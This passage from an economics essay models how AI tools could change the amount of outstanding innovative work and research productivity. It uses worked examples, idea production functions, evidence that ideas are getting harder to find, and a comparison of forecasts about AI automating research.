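Adoption can also raise productivity for a while without making later innovation easier. According to Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), some innovations stop adding to productivity growth once everyone who wants them has them. The effect lasts longer if an innovation prompts many others or improves research. An AI system that designs better experiments would probably have a longer effect on growth than one that drafts a plumber's invoices. Fast growth while a tool is spreading is therefore a poor guide to growth afterwards.

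### Five quantities and a worked example

It is easier to see where two forecasters disagree if they split the total into parts. Let W be the amount of outstanding work per year after a tool arrives, as a multiple of the amount before. Then

W = s × (g + n × r) + a,

where

- g is the output of existing innovators, as a multiple of what they produced before;
- n is the number of entrants for each existing innovator;
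- r is an entrant's chance of producing outstanding work, relative to an existing innovator's chance before the tool;
- s is the share of potentially outstanding work that survives later stages such as testing and review, relative to the share that survived before;
- a is the outstanding work that AI does by itself, relative to the old total.

For example, suppose 10,000 makers each produce one piece of work a year, and one piece in 100 is outstanding. That gives 100 outstanding pieces. A new tool then triples the number of makers. The original 10,000 produce 1.5 times as much, with the same proportion outstanding, so they now contribute 150. The 20,000 entrants produce one piece each and have a tenth of the original makers' chance, so they contribute 20. If later stages keep up and AI does nothing by itself, the total is 170, or 1.7 times the old level:

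W = 1 × (1.5 + 2 × 0.1) + 0 = 1.7.

Makers now produce 35,000 pieces a year, so only one piece in 206 is outstanding, although the number of outstanding pieces has risen by 70 percent.

Near these values, entry has little effect on the amount of outstanding work. Having 10 percent more entrants would raise it by only about 1 percent, while a 10 percent increase in existing makers' output would raise it by about 9 percent. A 10 percent improvement in survival through the later stages would raise it by 10 percent, because it applies to everyone's work.

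But the inputs are not equally uncertain. The table changes one at a time over a wide, invented range.

| Input | Low value | High value | Outstanding work, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of existing makers | Unchanged | 3 times as much | 1.2 to 3.2 |
| Entrants per existing maker | 0 | 10 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Entrants' relative chance | One hundredth | Equal | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| Survival through later stages | Half the old share | 1.2 times the old share | 0.85 to 2.0 |
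| AI's own work | None | 5 times the old total | 1.7 to 6.7 |

The estimate for AI's own work has the widest range because that work has no obvious limit. Among the other inputs, the entrants' chance of producing outstanding work and the output of existing makers matter most. The entrants' chance could be anywhere from near zero to nearly that of existing makers, depending on why they stayed out before. At the top of that range, entrants would produce more than half of all outstanding work.

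Later stages can even turn the gain into a loss. Suppose reviewers can still handle only 10,000 pieces a year and pick them at random from the 35,000. About 49 outstanding pieces would get through, half as many as before the tool arrived. If reviewers could recognise the best work, all 170 would get through.

Several inputs can also be wrong at once. If the tool brings in only one entrant for each existing maker, each entrant has a fiftieth of the old chance, existing makers produce 10 percent more, and the share of work that survives later stages falls to 70 percent of its old level, the total falls to 0.8 times its old level. If existing makers instead double their output, the tool brings in four entrants for each of them, each entrant has half the old chance, and the same share of work survives as before, the total rises to 4 times its old level. A forecaster should probably report a range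 at least that wide. In the experiments that Kahneman and Tversky review, people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the right answer, but the answer typically fell outside those ranges more than a quarter of the time.

### When ideas get harder to find

Knowledge doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of outstanding works. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. A count of achievements would include both, but the second refutation added much less to what people know.

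Economists describe the relationship between research and knowledge with an idea production function. In one common version,

growth of knowledge = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

Here S is research effort, α is a constant that sets the scale, and A is the stock of knowledge, which economists usually infer from productivity. The power λ is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If β is above zero, each percentage gain takes more effort as knowledge accumulates.

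Benjamin Jones (2022), in *Human Capital and Innovation*, describes three ways existing knowledge could make further research harder or easier. Researchers may find the best ideas first, which makes it harder to find better ones. They may combine existing ideas in new ways, so each discovery makes others possible. Or they may face a growing burden of knowledge, because they must learn more before they can add anything.

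Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared research effort with the growth it produced in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* For the United States as a whole, they measured effort as spending on research and other intellectual property, including software, music, books and films, divided by the pay of highly educated workers. Effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the early 21st century, but productivity growth did not. Growth per unit of effort, which they call research productivity, fell by a factor of 41. It halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

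They found similar declines in most of the fields they studied.

| What they measured | Annual change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | −5.3% | 13 |
| Density of computer chips | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 |
| New drugs | −3.5% | 20 |
| Lives saved from heart disease, per clinical trial | −7.2% | 10 |
| Cotton yields | −3.4% to +1.3% | 21, or no decline |

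The figures for corn and cotton depend on which research counts as relevant. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but density still grew by about 35 percent a year because research effort grew so quickly.

The 41-fold fall in research productivity depends on the value assumed for λ, so it doesn't mean that each idea has become 41 times as hard to find. Growth itself fell by less than half. The rest of the decline comes from assuming that 23 times as much effort should have produced 23 times as much growth (λ = 1). If λ is 0.5, that effort should have produced only 4.8 times as much growth (√23), and the same data imply an 8.5-fold fall in research productivity. With λ = 0.75, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity halved every 17 years instead of every 13.

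*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues that the data can't show whether the decline comes from ideas becoming harder to find or from science becoming worse at finding them. Bloom and colleagues also mention that companies may be doing more research just to protect their market position, or that governments may be funding less basic research. If the problem is how people organise research, a reform or a new tool could reverse some of the decline.

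Suppose the 10,000 makers' rise in outstanding work, to 1.7 times its old level, has the same effect as an equal rise in research effort. With λ = 0.5, knowledge would at first grow only about 1.3 times as fast (1.7^0.5 = 1.30), so productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year would rise to about 2 percent. Doubling the growth rate would require four times the research effort, and raising it tenfold would require 100 times.

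In this calculation, λ should cover only duplication. Some estimates of λ also allow for additional researchers being less talented, but the example already gives entrants a tenth of the usual chance, so including their lower talent in λ would count it twice.

The faster growth also fades if ideas keep getting harder to find. If research productivity keeps declining at the rate Bloom and colleagues report for the whole economy, a one-off rise in effort to 1.7 times its old level would offset about ten years of the decline.

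### What published forecasts assume

Economists are far from a consensus about AI's effect on growth, as Agrawal, McHale and Oettl observe. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), economic forecasters disagree most sharply about what share of tasks AI will affect, how fast companies will adopt it, and how much they will invest in the changes that make it useful. Those who forecast innovation also disagree about how much research AI will do by itself.

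In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a set of tasks divided between people and machines. In the model, progress depends on how many tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Jones combines the tasks with a harmonic mean, an average in which the weakest inputs count most, partly because it fits evidence on how research teams perform.

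Machines and other non-labour inputs make up about a third of research spending. If they became infinitely good at their present tasks, research would become only 2.25 times as fast. Removing the delays caused by machine tasks would speed up research by a factor of 1.5. The laboratory could then spend its whole budget on people instead of two thirds of it, which would speed up research by another factor of 1.5.

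That second gain depends on hiring 50% more people who are as good as the existing ones. If the remaining tasks required exceptional researchers and no more were available, the limit would be 1.5 instead of 2.25, even with perfect machines.

The limit rises sharply as AI takes over work that people now do.

| What machines do infinitely well | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks they already do | 1.44 times |
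| All of the tasks they already do | 2.25 times |
| Those tasks and a quarter of people's tasks | 4 times |
| Those tasks and 90 percent of people's tasks | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of people's research tasks, however well it does the others. The higher limits depend heavily on how easily one kind of work can replace another. A harmonic mean implies an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but with the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, the 225-fold limit falls to about 37-fold. Jones also expects the initial gain to be larger than the lasting one in fields where ideas get harder to find, and points out that AI could speed up mathematics far more than drug development, which needs physical experiments.

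Patel expects a much larger effect soon. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel was still "moderately bearish" about the short term. By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

Patel's case depends on AI research having clear measures of success, as mathematics does. One such measure is how well a model predicts text it has never seen. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses Cindy Wu's objection that most of the difficulty lies in defining good measures. Patel replies that several already exist, and that improvements made for one purpose often help with others. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text. If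 Wu is right, research taste could remain a bottleneck.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within three years, AI will set off a feedback loop in which better software speeds up research enough to produce much better software, even with a fixed supply of chips. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of the feedback loop above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That date and Patel's 2030 are forecasts of different events, so the ten years between them don't measure how much the two disagree.

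The idea production function helps to show what Erdil, Kokotajlo and Patel disagree about. Suppose better software lets the same chips do proportionally more AI research, so that research effort S is proportional to software quality A. Growth is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next, and if it is smaller, progress slows. For example, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.2, each doubling of software quality makes growth 1.23 times as fast. With the same λ and β = 0.8, each doubling cuts growth to 0.81 times its previous rate.

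Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the whole economy, assuming that λ is 1. A β of 0.2 would produce a runaway loop, but a β of 3.4 would not. Neither estimate is for AI software, so they don't establish whether it would produce such a loop. A fixed supply of chips may also lower λ, because AI researchers would compete for the chips they need to run experiments.

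Other forecasters put more weight on what happens outside the laboratory. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself, but argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. By contrast, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, assume that AI better than people in most fields already exists. They suggest the rising cost of ideas might then stop being a problem, and progress might instead depend on the areas where AI has least influence.

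| Forecast or scenario | Quantity that is large | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Jones | AI's work, if it can do most research tasks | Tasks that people still do |
| Patel | AI's own research | Little, once AI can do AI research |
| Erdil | AI's own research, but probably later | Fixed chips and data |
| Narayanan | Work that people do with AI | The time people need to adapt |
| Chatterji and colleagues | The supply of ideas | Areas that AI influences least |

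None of these forecasts depends on many more people becoming innovators, so even if a sceptic is right that few newcomers will do outstanding work, that doesn't rebut Patel. The rarity of exceptional people matters to these forecasts mainly if research still needs them for tasks that AI can't do.

### Measurements that would change a forecast

Counting first-time authors of top-cited papers would help to estimate the entrants' chance of outstanding work, which is the least certain human input. In the example with 10,000 original makers, entrants produce 20 of the 170 outstanding works, or 12 percent. If surveys showed a share of 30 percent and the other inputs stayed the same, entrants would have about a third of the original makers' chance instead of a tenth, and the total would be 2.1 times its old level instead of 1.7 times. New authors appear every year even without a new tool, so researchers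 would need to compare the share of new authors before and after the tool arrived.

Several other measurements would help to separate the five quantities and estimate how ideas become growth:

- **Outstanding work by the same people before and after they adopt a tool.** This measures the gain among existing innovators, if the standard stays fixed and a similar group without the tool provides a comparison.
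- **Newcomers' earlier attempts and reasons for staying out.** If most say they had never considered the work, rather than that they had tried and failed, a forecaster should expect more from them.
- **The time that promising work waits for testing or review.** If the wait grows as output rises, the forecast should assume that less work survives. It should also allow for how well reviewers pick out the best.
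- **The problems that AI systems attempted and failed to solve.** Published successes alone don't give a success rate.
- **How often separate teams make the same discovery.** If duplication rises with the number of researchers, λ is lower and extra effort adds less to knowledge.
- **Research effort and results in fields that use AI heavily.** If research productivity stopped falling there but kept falling in similar fields, that would be evidence that AI is making ideas easier to find. Researchers would have to count spending on computing as well as on people, or AI would appear to produce ideas for free.
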